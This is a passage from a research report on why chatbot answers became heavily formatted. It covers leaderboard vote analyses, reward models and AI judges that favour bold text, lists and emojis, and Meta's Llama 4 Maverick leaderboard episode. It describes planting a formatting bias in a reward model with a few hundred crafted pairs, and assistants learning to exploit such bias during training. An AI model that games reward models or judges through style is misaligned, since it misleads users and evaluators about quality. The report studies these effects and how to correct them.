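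Users' tastes also vary widely. If they follow a bell curve, as Caoui assumes, about 53% of users like emojis, 56% like bold text and 60% like tables, and in each case the rest dislike it. A user whose taste for emojis is one standard deviation above average would choose the answer with an emoji 78% of the time, compared with 25% for a user one standard deviation below.

These splits are less certain than the averages. The 2025 data have only 1.2 comparisons per session and can't link one session to another, so the estimates depend heavily on the assumed bell curve. If they are roughly right, large groups want opposite things even though the average effect is small, and any default style will annoy many people. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* finds a related problem in simulations based on the site's data. The top of a single Bradley–Terry ranking can leave out models that a large group of users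 would prefer to every model there.

Caoui's estimates also suggest that a year's growth in formatting had only a small effect on votes. If two answers were equal except that one had the extra headings, bold text, list items, tables and emojis that the average answer gained between 2024 and 2025, a user with average tastes would choose the more formatted one about 53% of the time. If they differed only in the extra length, 432 tokens, the user would choose the longer one about 56% of the time. Voters' taste for formatting thus seems too weak to explain its rapid growth, unless training amplified that taste or developers competed for very small gains.

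Caoui simulated how much users benefited from the models available in July 2024 and in July 2025, then repeated the 2025 simulation with the style of the answers held at its 2024 average. The benefit rose by 38% if users pick the best model for every question, and by 54% if they stick with one company. More capable models account for about 60% of the gain, and changes in style for the rest. Based on a survey that valued chatbot use at $98 a month in 2024, the changes in style were worth roughly $15 to $22 a month per user.

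That figure is an upper limit for formatting, and probably a high one. It also includes tone, reading difficulty and length, and Caoui notes that longer answers are often more complete. He expects Chatbot Arena's voters to notice small differences in formatting more than ordinary users would, which would also inflate the estimate. The calculation assumes that people benefit from whatever they vote for.

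### Votes on another leaderboard

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar test with different users. Scale AI, which supplies training data, runs a chat app that occasionally shows users two answers during a normal conversation, one from the model they are using and one from another. Users can skip the comparison. They come from every inhabited continent, have a median age of 31 and mostly hold a degree, so they don't represent the public either. But about 60% of them took part in three comparisons or fewer, which makes them more like casual users than enthusiasts.

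Scale's regression includes the differences between two answers in length, number of Markdown elements and loading time. Voters' preference increased with all three, so the preference for formatting is not unique to Chatbot Arena. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%, with ties making up much of the rest.

OpenAI's o3 shows how a lack of formatting can lower a model's rank. Scale used o3's answers exactly as the API returned them, often without Markdown. Correcting for Markdown alone moved o3 from 9th place to 5th, though with all three corrections it was 9th again. On Chatbot Arena, o3 was one of the heaviest users of tables, so how heavily a model formats its answers can depend on how a site sets it up.

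The result for loading time is a reason to be cautious about all these coefficients. Few people enjoy waiting for an answer, but Scale AI suggests that users may take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought. It also says the regression may omit another factor that explains the preference. Caoui found that voters liked reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, less than their benchmark scores would predict. He attributed this to their slowness but couldn't test it, because his data don't include response times. The formatting coefficients could be misleading in the same way, because voters may like something else about answers with more formatting.

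### Tests still missing

LMSYS points out that step-by-step reasoning makes an answer longer and may also make it more likely to be correct. The regression can't separate the effects of length and correctness on the vote. Lists raise the same problem, because a model may write an unusually long list when it has unusually many good points to make. The regression includes each model's identity, so the formatting coefficients depend mostly on answers where a model used more or less formatting than it usually does.

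A randomised test would avoid this problem by randomly showing users either a plain or a formatted version of the same answer against the same rival. LMSYS planned randomised trials of length and Markdown in 2024, but Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), which runs to late October, lists no results from them.

The changelog has no newer style coefficients either, so the April 2025 figures describe votes on models that have since been replaced several times. They may not apply to other products. In August 2025 the site found that style affected votes differently for assistants that search the web, and it returned to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model as the default for their leaderboard. Outside researchers can update some of the estimates with LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which provides the code for the style-controlled rankings and works with the conversations the site has released.

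Better samples of voters are also possible. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), a study by the survey company Prolific, drew on 23,404 participants and weighted the results to match census data. The same approach could show whether the general public shares the tastes of Chatbot Arena's users.

Even a randomised test with representative voters would measure only which answer people like. Users usually vote soon after reading, before trying a suggested recipe or buying a recommended phone. Headings and bold text could help them find the important point, or make it easy to miss a warning in the paragraph below. To find out which, researchers would have to give people plain and formatted versions of the same answer and test what they understood.

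## Reward models and AI judges that favour lists, bold and emojis

Chatbot Arena's voters care only a little about formatting, but assistants are often trained with a reward model or an AI judge rather than directly on people's choices, and these may favour formatting more consistently than people do. Zhang and colleagues traced this bias from labelled pairs to reward models and then to trained assistants. Their models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, are more than two years old, but tests from 2025 and 2026 found the same bias in newer reward models and most newer judges.

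### Answers that differ only in formatting

Zhang and colleagues used pairs of answers that were identical except for one formatting pattern, with 200 pairs for each pattern. The answers came from seven small open models responding to Chatbot Arena prompts. A tie counts as half a win, so a 50% win rate means no bias.

| Formatted version chosen (%) | Bold | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 |
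| Skywork-Critic | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3 | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 |
| OffsetBias-RM | 77.5 | 84 | 28 |
| Zephyr | 37.5 | 50 | 26.5 |

GPT-4 Turbo served as an AI judge, and the other six are open models that score or compare answers. The list figures for GPT-4 Turbo and Zephyr are uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues also report wins, ties and losses that imply 71% for GPT-4 Turbo and 82% for Zephyr.

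All but one of the models favoured bold text, and most favoured lists. They differed on emojis, and three of the six open models usually gave lower scores to answers with them.

A high percentage shows that a bias is consistent, but the bias could be small. A reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so if bold text added 0.01 points to every score, the bold version would win all 200 comparisons. People are less predictable, so a mild taste for bold might lead them to choose it 55% of the time. Training depends on the size of the score difference, which these percentages don't measure.

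A slight imbalance in the labels can become a consistent bias. In the 700,000 pairs used to train FsfairX, 0.49% of the preferred answers and 0.61% of the rejected ones contained an emoji. FsfairX then chose the version without emojis 85% of the time. But label counts don't always predict which format a model will favour. In Zephyr's training data, bold text was slightly more common in the preferred answers, yet Zephyr usually chose the plain version.

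Zhang and colleagues also compared the labels that people and GPT-4 gave to ordinary answers.

| Answers with the pattern (%) | Human votes: preferred | Human votes: rejected | GPT-4: preferred | GPT-4: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 7.61 | 4.54 | 42.76 | 16.78 |
| Lists | 38.84 | 31.67 | 61.73 | 49.96 |
| Emojis | 0.73 | 0.62 | 1.99 | 1.40 |

They conclude that people and GPT-4 both favour bold text and lists, but that only GPT-4 favours emojis. The evidence on emojis is thin. In the 49,865 comparisons that people voted on, about 364 winning answers and 309 losing ones had an emoji, which is at most a slight advantage for emojis. GPT-4's labels come from a benchmark with answers from 258 models, and the better models may simply have used more formatting. Stronger evidence comes from the test with identical content, which suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favours emojis, and from the near-zero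 emoji coefficient on Chatbot Arena, which suggests that voters are indifferent to them.

### Planting a bias in a reward model

Zhang and colleagues tested how much biased data it takes to make a reward model favour formatting. They started with UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by GPT-4, deleted the examples that contained bold text or lists, and trained a reward model on the rest. Then they added a small number of pairs in which the formatted version always beat its plain copy, and trained again.

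| Biased pairs added | Bold version chosen | List version chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |

Each row adds pairs for one pattern. The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs.

The few planted pairs probably had such a large effect because their answers differed only in formatting, so nothing else could explain the labels. The cleaned dataset also had no examples in which a formatted answer lost. Two ordinary answers differ in many ways, such as accuracy, tone and length, and a reward model has to learn which difference mattered. A few hundred ordinary labels from raters who like lists would therefore have less effect.

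The imbalance in real preference data is weaker but spans far more pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers had a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. The researchers also had a language model answer 100 Chatbot Arena questions, writing each answer with and without a list. Four reward models trained on the preference dataset and three AI judges chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time.

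People mostly favoured lists too. Three annotators voted on the better version in each pair, and the reward models differed from the majority in only about 15% of pairs. This was the lowest disagreement for any of the five traits Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, and for jargon and vagueness it exceeded 50%. If a reward model chooses the list in 89.5% of pairs and differs from the majority in 15%, the majority must have chosen the list in at least 74.5%. But majority voting exaggerates a shared preference. If the annotators voted independently, each would need to choose the list only about 67% of the time to produce that result, which is close to the 65.5% in the training data.

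### Why training amplifies the habit

Zhang and colleagues next used these reward models to train assistants. In the first experiment, Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote five answers to each of 59,000 prompts. A reward model ranked the answers, and the researchers used DPO to train Llama on the best and worst answer to each prompt. They did this with each of four reward models, and all four resulting assistants used more bold text and lists than the original Llama. This happened even with the reward model trained without planted pairs, so deleting formatted examples from its training data hadn't prevented the increase.

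The second experiment started from a version of Llama 3 8B that had only been fine-tuned and almost never used bold. The reward model had been trained on planted pairs for both bold text and lists.

| Training method | Answers with bold | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| DPO on one fixed set of answers | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| DPO in three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% |

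All three methods used the same number of prompts, but ordinary DPO learned only from answers that the original model had written. At the start, 0.37% of answers had bold text. If the five answers to a prompt are independent, fewer than 2 in 100 prompts would have an answer with bold text for the reward model to favour.

Iterative DPO has three rounds, and the assistant writes new answers before each one. Once 20% of its answers contain bold text, about two-thirds of prompts produce both bold and plain answers, so the reward model has many more chances to reward bold. After one round, which used a third of the prompts, the assistant was already about as biased as it was after ordinary DPO on all of them. PPO also learns from new answers throughout training.

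Iterative DPO also loosens the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Zhang and colleagues updated the reference model each round, so the penalty measured only how far the assistant had moved since the previous round. Each round can therefore multiply the odds of a formatted answer again, and a score difference that has little effect in one round can have a larger one after several.

An assistant can also add a list to almost any answer, even when it lacks the knowledge to explain the subject better. Some of the increase appears even without further training. When Zhang and colleagues had Llama write more candidate answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the share with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

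Results from an earlier assistant, built by other researchers, suggest that the problem can arise without planted pairs. That assistant had the same starting model and also used iterative DPO, but its reward model was trained on a larger collection of ordinary preference data. Bold text appeared in 41.5% of its answers, more than for any assistant in the table.

This helps explain how a weak preference among voters could produce rapid growth in formatting. The reward model applies the preference consistently, and repeated training on the assistant's own answers compounds it. But the experiments cover only small open models, and commercial developers may use reward models with better controls.

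### When the wrong answer has the better formatting

*RM-Bench* (2024) is a harder test than choosing between answers that differ only in formatting, because a preference for formatting can lead to picking a wrong answer. For each prompt, it has a right and a wrong answer, each written in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. The right answer has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs, the styles match in Normal pairs, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in Hard pairs. Random guessing would score 50%.

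A leading reward model of the time, from the Skywork series, scored 46.6% on the Hard pairs. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested six open reward models and found Hard scores between 33.9% and 53.7%. The reward model for Tülu 3, the family whose answers gained so many lists in preference training, scored lowest. It chose the right answer in 73.8% of Normal pairs but only 33.9% of Hard ones, so it often preferred a wrong answer written in a more elaborate style.

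These scores reflect both length and formatting, since some of the Hard pairs set a short answer against a long plain one. *SteerRM* gives a rough idea of how much is due to Markdown. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that can often be interpreted, such as one that responds to the asterisks around bold text. They found the features that responded most reliably to Markdown and switched off ten of them while the reward model scored answers.

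Removing these features raised accuracy on the Hard pairs by 7.3 points on average, which closed about a quarter of the average 28-point gap between Normal and Hard. Length probably explains much of the rest, though the method may also have missed some of the effect of Markdown.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, reweighted the training data instead. They estimated how each preference pair affected the reward model's errors on the Easy and Hard pairs, then gave more weight to the pairs that reduced its reliance on style. They trained a new reward model this way without collecting more data.

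| Accuracy (%) | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 reward model | 91.9 | 73.8 | 33.9 |
| With Markdown features switched off | 86.4 | 73.6 | 44.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B reward model | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| With reweighted training data | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |

Both methods lower accuracy on the Easy pairs, where a bias towards formatting favours the right answer. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same in all three columns. The reweighted model comes closer, but its Easy score is still 17 points above its Hard score.

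Both experiments relied on models and data from 2024, so they don't show how biased the newest reward models are. Wang and colleagues report that the open reward models least affected by length and formatting were trained on 26 million carefully selected pairs, which a large developer could obtain. The reward models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini aren't public, so outsiders can't run the same test on them.

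### Separating formatting from quality

Zhang and colleagues tried a remedy that changes how the reward model learns. Their version has two outputs, called heads. One gives a score q for quality and the other a score f for formatting, and the two together have to explain the label:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−((qA + fA) − (qB + fB))))

The ranking loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the rater's actual choice. By itself, it would let either head learn the preference for lists. A second loss prevents this:

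correlation loss = |corr(q, n)| − corr(f, n)

Here n is the number of bold words or list items in an answer, and corr is the correlation across a batch of answers. The correlation loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with the count and the formatting score is perfectly correlated with it. Training minimises the ranking loss plus a weighted correlation loss, so the formatting head learns the preference for lists and the quality head learns the remaining preferences.

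The developer should then keep the quality head and discard the other. Zhang and colleagues write that they evaluate with the formatting head, but this must be a slip. That head learns to give higher scores to answers with more bold text and lists, so it would choose the formatted version almost every time, while their results are close to 50%. They took the design from *ODIN* (2024), which separates quality from length and keeps only the quality head.

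| Training | Bold chosen | Lists chosen | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| Two heads | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2 | 72.8 | 82.9 | 89.7 |
| Formatted answers deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 |

The last four columns show accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, excluding pairs in which only one answer had bold text or a list. The two-headed model lost almost all of its bias without becoming less accurate overall. Deleting every pair with bold text or lists also removed the bias, but it removed 57% of the data, and accuracy fell in all four categories.

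Bold text was harder to correct for than lists because fewer than 2% of the answers had any. Many batches therefore had none, which made the correlation unstable. In an early version, correcting for bold lowered accuracy on chat from 98.3% to 84.2%. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by grouping the pairs with bold text together and skipping the correlation loss in batches without any.

They didn't train an assistant with the corrected reward model. *ODIN* trained assistants with a reward model corrected for length, and these scored better than ordinary assistants that wrote answers of similar length. The same approach may well work for formatting, but a reward model that is unbiased on a fixed set of answers can still have weaknesses that an assistant finds during training.

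The correlation loss also doesn't distinguish useful lists from needless ones. If good recipes usually have numbered steps, a quality score unrelated to list items may undervalue those recipes. Slides that Google DeepMind presented at a 2025 machine learning conference describe the underlying difficulty. Both answers in each pair respond to the same prompt, so it is hard for a reward model to separate what the prompt calls for from unrelated habits like Markdown and emojis.

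Bharadwaj and colleagues reversed the planting experiment by adding training pairs in which the version with a list, jargon or another suspect trait lost. Averaged across all five traits, the gap between how often models and people chose the biased version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects the scores for length, bold text, exclamation marks and paragraph breaks without changing the training.

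Correcting some biases doesn't automatically correct others. OffsetBias-RM is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several biases, but not formatting bias. It chose bold text less often than FsfairX did, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

### AI judges in 2025 and 2026

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five AI judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose Markdown minus the share in which it chose prose.

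| Judge | Bias towards Markdown |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 |

On this scale, GPT-4 Turbo's bias towards bold text in the older test was 0.79, so two newer judges were nearly as biased. GPT-4o's low score shows that a strong bias isn't inevitable. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured Markdown even though it slightly preferred shorter answers, so its bias towards formatting wasn't just a preference for longer answers.

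Two people also rated 30 of the pairs and chose Markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. Soumik takes this to confirm that the judges are biased and that Markdown isn't really easier to read. The sample is too small to settle whether Markdown is easier to read, and people showed a clearer preference for lists in the test by Bharadwaj and colleagues. But two unusual annotators can't easily explain a gap of up to 40 points.

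GPT-4 sometimes favoured formatting over content. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, two answers to a problem about a building's shadow were correct, and GPT-4 preferred the one with more rigorous notation. It switched to the other answer after the researchers added bold text to it. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025) found that answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Having judges rate accuracy separately from other qualities made AI judges more reliable, but didn't significantly help crowd workers.

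AI judges matter for training because developers also use them to label preference data. They may explain the spread of emojis better than voters do. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with emojis 86.75% of the time, while several reward models rejected it, so a developer's choice of judge could affect whether its assistant learned to use emojis. That would fit the uneven use of emojis across assistants. This is a guess, because developers rarely disclose which judges they used, and the emoji result comes from judges that are now old.

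### Benchmarks with AI judges

AlpacaEval has GPT-4 compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4's own answers. Zhang and colleagues found heavy formatting among the top models on AlpacaEval. Google's Gemma 2 9B used bold text in 87% of its answers, and two versions that other researchers had trained further used it in 91% and 96%. Lists became slightly more common in one version and slightly less common in the other. Most of the formatting was therefore already in Google's model before the further training.

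A version of AlpacaEval corrects for length but not for formatting. In the second training experiment, the assistant's length-corrected win rate rose from 10.2% to 33.1% after three rounds of DPO, while its scores on two maths tests and a coding test changed by less than four points. Its conversational answers may have improved, which those tests don't measure. But the judge favours bold text and lists, and the assistant had learned to use far more of both, so part of the higher win rate probably came from formatting.

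Zhang and colleagues also ranked eight models on AlpacaEval's prompts, first with an ordinary reward model and then with the corrected one. With the correction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 3rd to 1st and Llama 3 70B fell from 2nd to 5th. Claude models had also risen when Chatbot Arena introduced style control. A bias towards formatting could also affect Arena-Hard, which takes difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena and has an AI judge compare the answers. A developer that uses such tests to choose between its models could unintentionally select the more heavily formatted one, even if no user had asked for the formatting.

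## Llama 4 Maverick: one model for the leaderboard, another for release

In April 2025, Meta took second place on Chatbot Arena with a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it never released. This version wrote longer, livelier and more heavily formatted answers than the one people could download. The episode is direct evidence that a developer will submit a model to a leaderboard whose style differs from that of the model it releases, but it doesn't show how much the formatting helped the ranking.

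### The launch and the discovery

Meta released Maverick on 5 April with open weights, so anyone could download and run it. On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison quoted a launch announcement by Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI. In one sentence, Al-Dahle praised the model's performance for its cost and cited a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". Only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

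Meta openly labeled the leaderboard version experimental, listing it as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Meta didn't mention this was a different model from the freely available one. Many users assumed the two were the same. Digital Watch reports that when they tried the released Maverick, they quickly noticed it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on the site.

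Chatbot Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons, with the prompts, the answers and the users' votes. The Decoder (2025) found that this version consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers, often with emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's team faulted Meta for not making it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The team promised to update its rules and add the released version to the leaderboard.

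Meta's spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, replied that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and called this one a chat-optimised version that "also performs well on LMArena". The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, which quotes Gabriel, adds that Meta hadn't explicitly broken LMArena's rules. Gabriel's "also" makes the high rank sound like a by-product, but LMArena's team said Meta had customised the model to please voters.

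The released version did much worse. By 11 April it was in 32nd place, according to a user's post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. It ranked below three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### How the two versions differed

Findeis and colleagues measured the difference in style between the two versions. They couldn't run the experimental version, so they took its answers from the published comparisons, had the released version answer the same prompts, and used an AI judge to compare each pair.

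| Trait | Strength for the experimental version |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold and italics | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 |
| Engages more actively with the user | 0.95 |
| More personal pronouns | 0.94 |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | −0.14 |
| More formal | −0.37 |
| More concise | −0.75 |

Strength is wins minus losses as a share of all pairs, so a value of 0.97 means the experimental version gave the more verbose answer at least 97% of the time. The top values are close to the maximum of 1, but they show only how often the two versions differed, not by how much.

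The small negative value for following the requested format may matter more than it seems to, because most prompts don't ask for a particular format and the trait can apply to only some of the pairs. In those pairs, the experimental version may often have ignored the user's request.

### Choosing the variant that voters like

A high rank is valuable publicity, as Al-Dahle's announcement shows. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes Chatbot Arena as having enormous influence on the media, the AI industry and academic research. Developers can also enter several unreleased variants on the site under code names, see how each one scores, and decide which to publish.

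Singh and colleagues looked for such variants in comparisons from January to March 2025. They found 10 from Google, 27 from Meta and none from academic labs. Meta's 27 all appeared shortly before the release of Llama 4, and the company had another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for questions about images.

A developer that picks the highest-scoring of many variants gains partly through luck. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, and the top variant's score is probably a little too high. That advantage disappears as new votes come in. But voters may also really like some variants more than others, and the advantage from picking one of those lasts.

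The lasting advantage is the one that can spread formatting. Suppose the appeal of 27 variants follows a bell curve. The most appealing variant would on average be about two standard deviations above the mean. If formatting has a correlation of 0.3 with appeal, that variant would on average be about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean in formatting. Formatting would therefore spread even if nobody at the company liked it or looked at it.

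### The dispute over private testing

Singh and colleagues argue that private testing distorts the ranking, but they report the simulated gain inconsistently. Their summary of findings gives about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20. Testing more variants should increase the gain, so the two figures can't come from the same simulation.

Arena, the company that now runs the site, replied that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, and that the researchers had chosen the size of that difference arbitrarily. Arena calculated that a developer gains about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. On the site's scale, which is modeled on chess ratings, an 11-point lead means winning 51.6% of comparisons, and a 100-point lead means winning 64%.

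Arena's estimate is close to what luck alone would produce. After 3,000 votes, a score typically misses its true value by about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high. The estimate therefore seems to leave out real differences between variants. Arena accepts that better variants score higher and considers this a benefit, because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the best model on Chatbot Arena is the one voters prefer, and they judge style as well as content.

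Singh and colleagues also ran a test on the site, using models from the AI company Cohere. Two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different variants of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Arena pointed out that the margins of error overlap for the identical copies, and overlap slightly for the different variants. The test is weak evidence about the benefits of selection, but it shows that many models have similar scores. Maverick's 30-place gap may therefore reflect a smaller difference in score than it suggests.

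Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that the site showed one of those models less often than commercial rivals. Arena sells evaluations to AI labs, according to its *FAQ*.

They also disagree about whether the testing was fair. Singh and colleagues believe that only some developers knew they could test several variants. Arena answers that it published its rules in March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many variants as the site can handle. It says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

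Private testing also gives developers conversations to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge instead of human votes. AI judges tend to favour Markdown, however, which makes the result more relevant to formatting. The model may have won more often partly because it learned the style of answers on the site, though the win rates don't show how much of the gain came from style and how much from content.

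### Whether formatting won the votes

Meta promoted a plainer model using the score of a heavily styled experimental version, but the styling may not explain that score. The experimental version also wrote longer and more enthusiastic answers, and voters on the site reward both. Formatting has only a small effect on votes once length is held constant. The content of the answers may also have differed.

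In the same month, Arena published an extension of style control to emojis and tone. With these corrections, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok 3 fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. This is some evidence that style as a whole had raised Maverick's position, but the new ranking applies all the corrections together, so it can't show how much of the fall was due to formatting.

The published comparisons could help answer this. A researcher could select those in which the experimental version's answer was about as long and enthusiastic as its rival's, then check whether it won more often when it had more formatting. There might be few of these, because the model was so consistently verbose and cheerful.

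It is also unclear whether other developers did the same. Singh and colleagues point to a week in November 2024 when a Google model reached first place, an OpenAI model overtook it six days later, and a second Google model regained the lead the next day. They infer that developers were testing several variants at once, since building a new model takes longer than a week. That is plausible, but a developer can test several variants and still release the one that was ranked. The researchers also didn't have the private variants' scores, so they couldn't tell from their count whether the more formatted ones scored higher.

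The case also only partly supports the benchmark explanation. The leaderboard gave Meta a reason to enter a heavily styled model, but the model it released was plainer. Leaderboards could have increased formatting in the products people use only if developers also released the styles that won votes, and Meta's example shows that they don't have to.

### The rules since 2025

The site's first rule changes dealt with lucky scores. In a policy dated 27 May 2025, LMArena (2025) said that every developer could test several variants before a release. If a developer tested more than 10 in parallel, the site would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. In September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" tag for any model it had tested anonymously before release, regardless of the number of variants. New votes correct a lucky score, but not an advantage that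 comes from a style voters like.

A later rule addresses the mismatch between the two Mavericks. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, allows a developer to have a score published up to two weeks before a model's general release. The developer must first confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the public version.

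Arena's newer *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* keeps this rule, but asks for written confirmation only from developers that use the early-release option. Other models qualify if they are available to the public worldwide through open weights, an API or a service such as ChatGPT. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena wrote that it had always published results only for publicly available models. That is hard to reconcile with the second-place ranking of a Maverick version that Meta never released.

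Developers could also adjust a model's style through its system prompt. The April 2026 rules let them choose the system prompt for their model on the site. The newer version omits this permission but doesn't forbid the practice.

Developers may still test many variants and release the one that scores best. If the ranked model must match the released one, a developer that wants a high rank has to release a model with the style that earned it. The rule makes the ranking represent released models more accurately, but it could also bring voters' tastes into products more directly.

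Style control reduces the incentive to do this, and it now appears to be part of the default ranking. When Arena switched its search leaderboard back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model in August 2025, it presented the change as an exception. In October 2026, the model-tracking site LLM Reference also described the style-controlled text ranking as the default. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the correction, so readers can compare them.

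A model like the experimental Maverick would gain less from its long, formatted answers under this default. Its enthusiasm might still help, because the original style control doesn't correct for tone or emojis. In April 2025, Arena planned to start correcting for them in every category soon. If the default ranking still doesn't correct for them, developers can gain votes by making their models more cheerful, and emojis may spread too.

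## Markdown in training text and on the screen

Raters can reward Markdown only if a model already writes it, and people usually see it as formatting only if the chat window renders it. Training text and chat windows therefore help explain why assistants use Markdown at all. They explain the growth between 2024 and 2025 much less well, because there is no evidence that either changed enough in that time to cause it.

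### What models learn from their training text

A good deal of pre-training text comes from GitHub, Stack Overflow and Reddit, where people write in Markdown. Freeburg describes training collections as saturated with Markdown and argues that models learn from them to divide text into headed sections and lists. But, as Freeburg acknowledges, nobody has published a precise figure for how much of this text is Markdown.

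According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta removed all Markdown markers from its web data because it found that a model trained mainly on web pages performed worse with Markdown in its training text than with plain text. This makes Freeburg's description doubtful for the Llama models in the experiments.

Llama learned some Markdown anyway. Freeburg had two versions of Llama 3.1 8B write essays on ten topics, one with only pre-training and one that Meta had tuned to follow instructions. The pre-trained version produced the 28 Markdown features mentioned earlier, or 3.4 per 1,000 words, and the tuned version only 5, or 0.5 per 1,000. Meta applied its filter to web pages, and 17% of the training tokens were code, so the Markdown may have come from documentation stored with the code.

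The later stages of training seem to have reduced formatting in this family. But the counts are small, and one or two essays could contain most of the 28 features. In Freeburg's main experiment, the tuned model used 1.9 features per 1,000 words, more than three times its rate here.

Sun and colleagues found that models with only pre-training mostly write plain text, which seems to conflict with Freeburg's result. But they gave those models extracts from a web-text dataset to continue, while they gave the tuned models questions and requests. A model continuing plain web text will probably write more plain text, so the comparison may overstate how much formatting the later training stages add.

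Example answers can pass on a style more directly. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model and a Gemma model on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling their answers apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above guessing. They also fine-tuned two copies of a Qwen model, one on Llama's answers and one on Gemma's, and the classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. The classifier used wording as well as formatting, so these figures don't measure formatting alone.

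Copying of this kind could have spread heavy formatting from one developer to another, but by itself it would only bring other models up to the level of the most formatted one. Headings became almost five times as common on Chatbot Arena in a year. For training text to explain that, developers would have had to choose increasingly formatted examples. Some may have done so, but then the explanation is whatever made them prefer those examples.

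### Asking for plain prose

Freeburg's main experiment tested how easily an instruction can remove the formatting. Twelve models from five developers wrote 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics, first with no style instructions and then with instructions to write flowing paragraphs without Markdown, headings, bullets, bold text or lists. Each model wrote about 10,000 words per condition, except Gemini 2.5 Pro, which covered only three topics.

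| Per 1,000 words | Markdown features, no instruction | Em dashes, no instruction | Em dashes, plain prose requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.3 | 10.6 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.0 | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.2 | 8.3 | 1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 5.4 | 7.5 | 0.2 |
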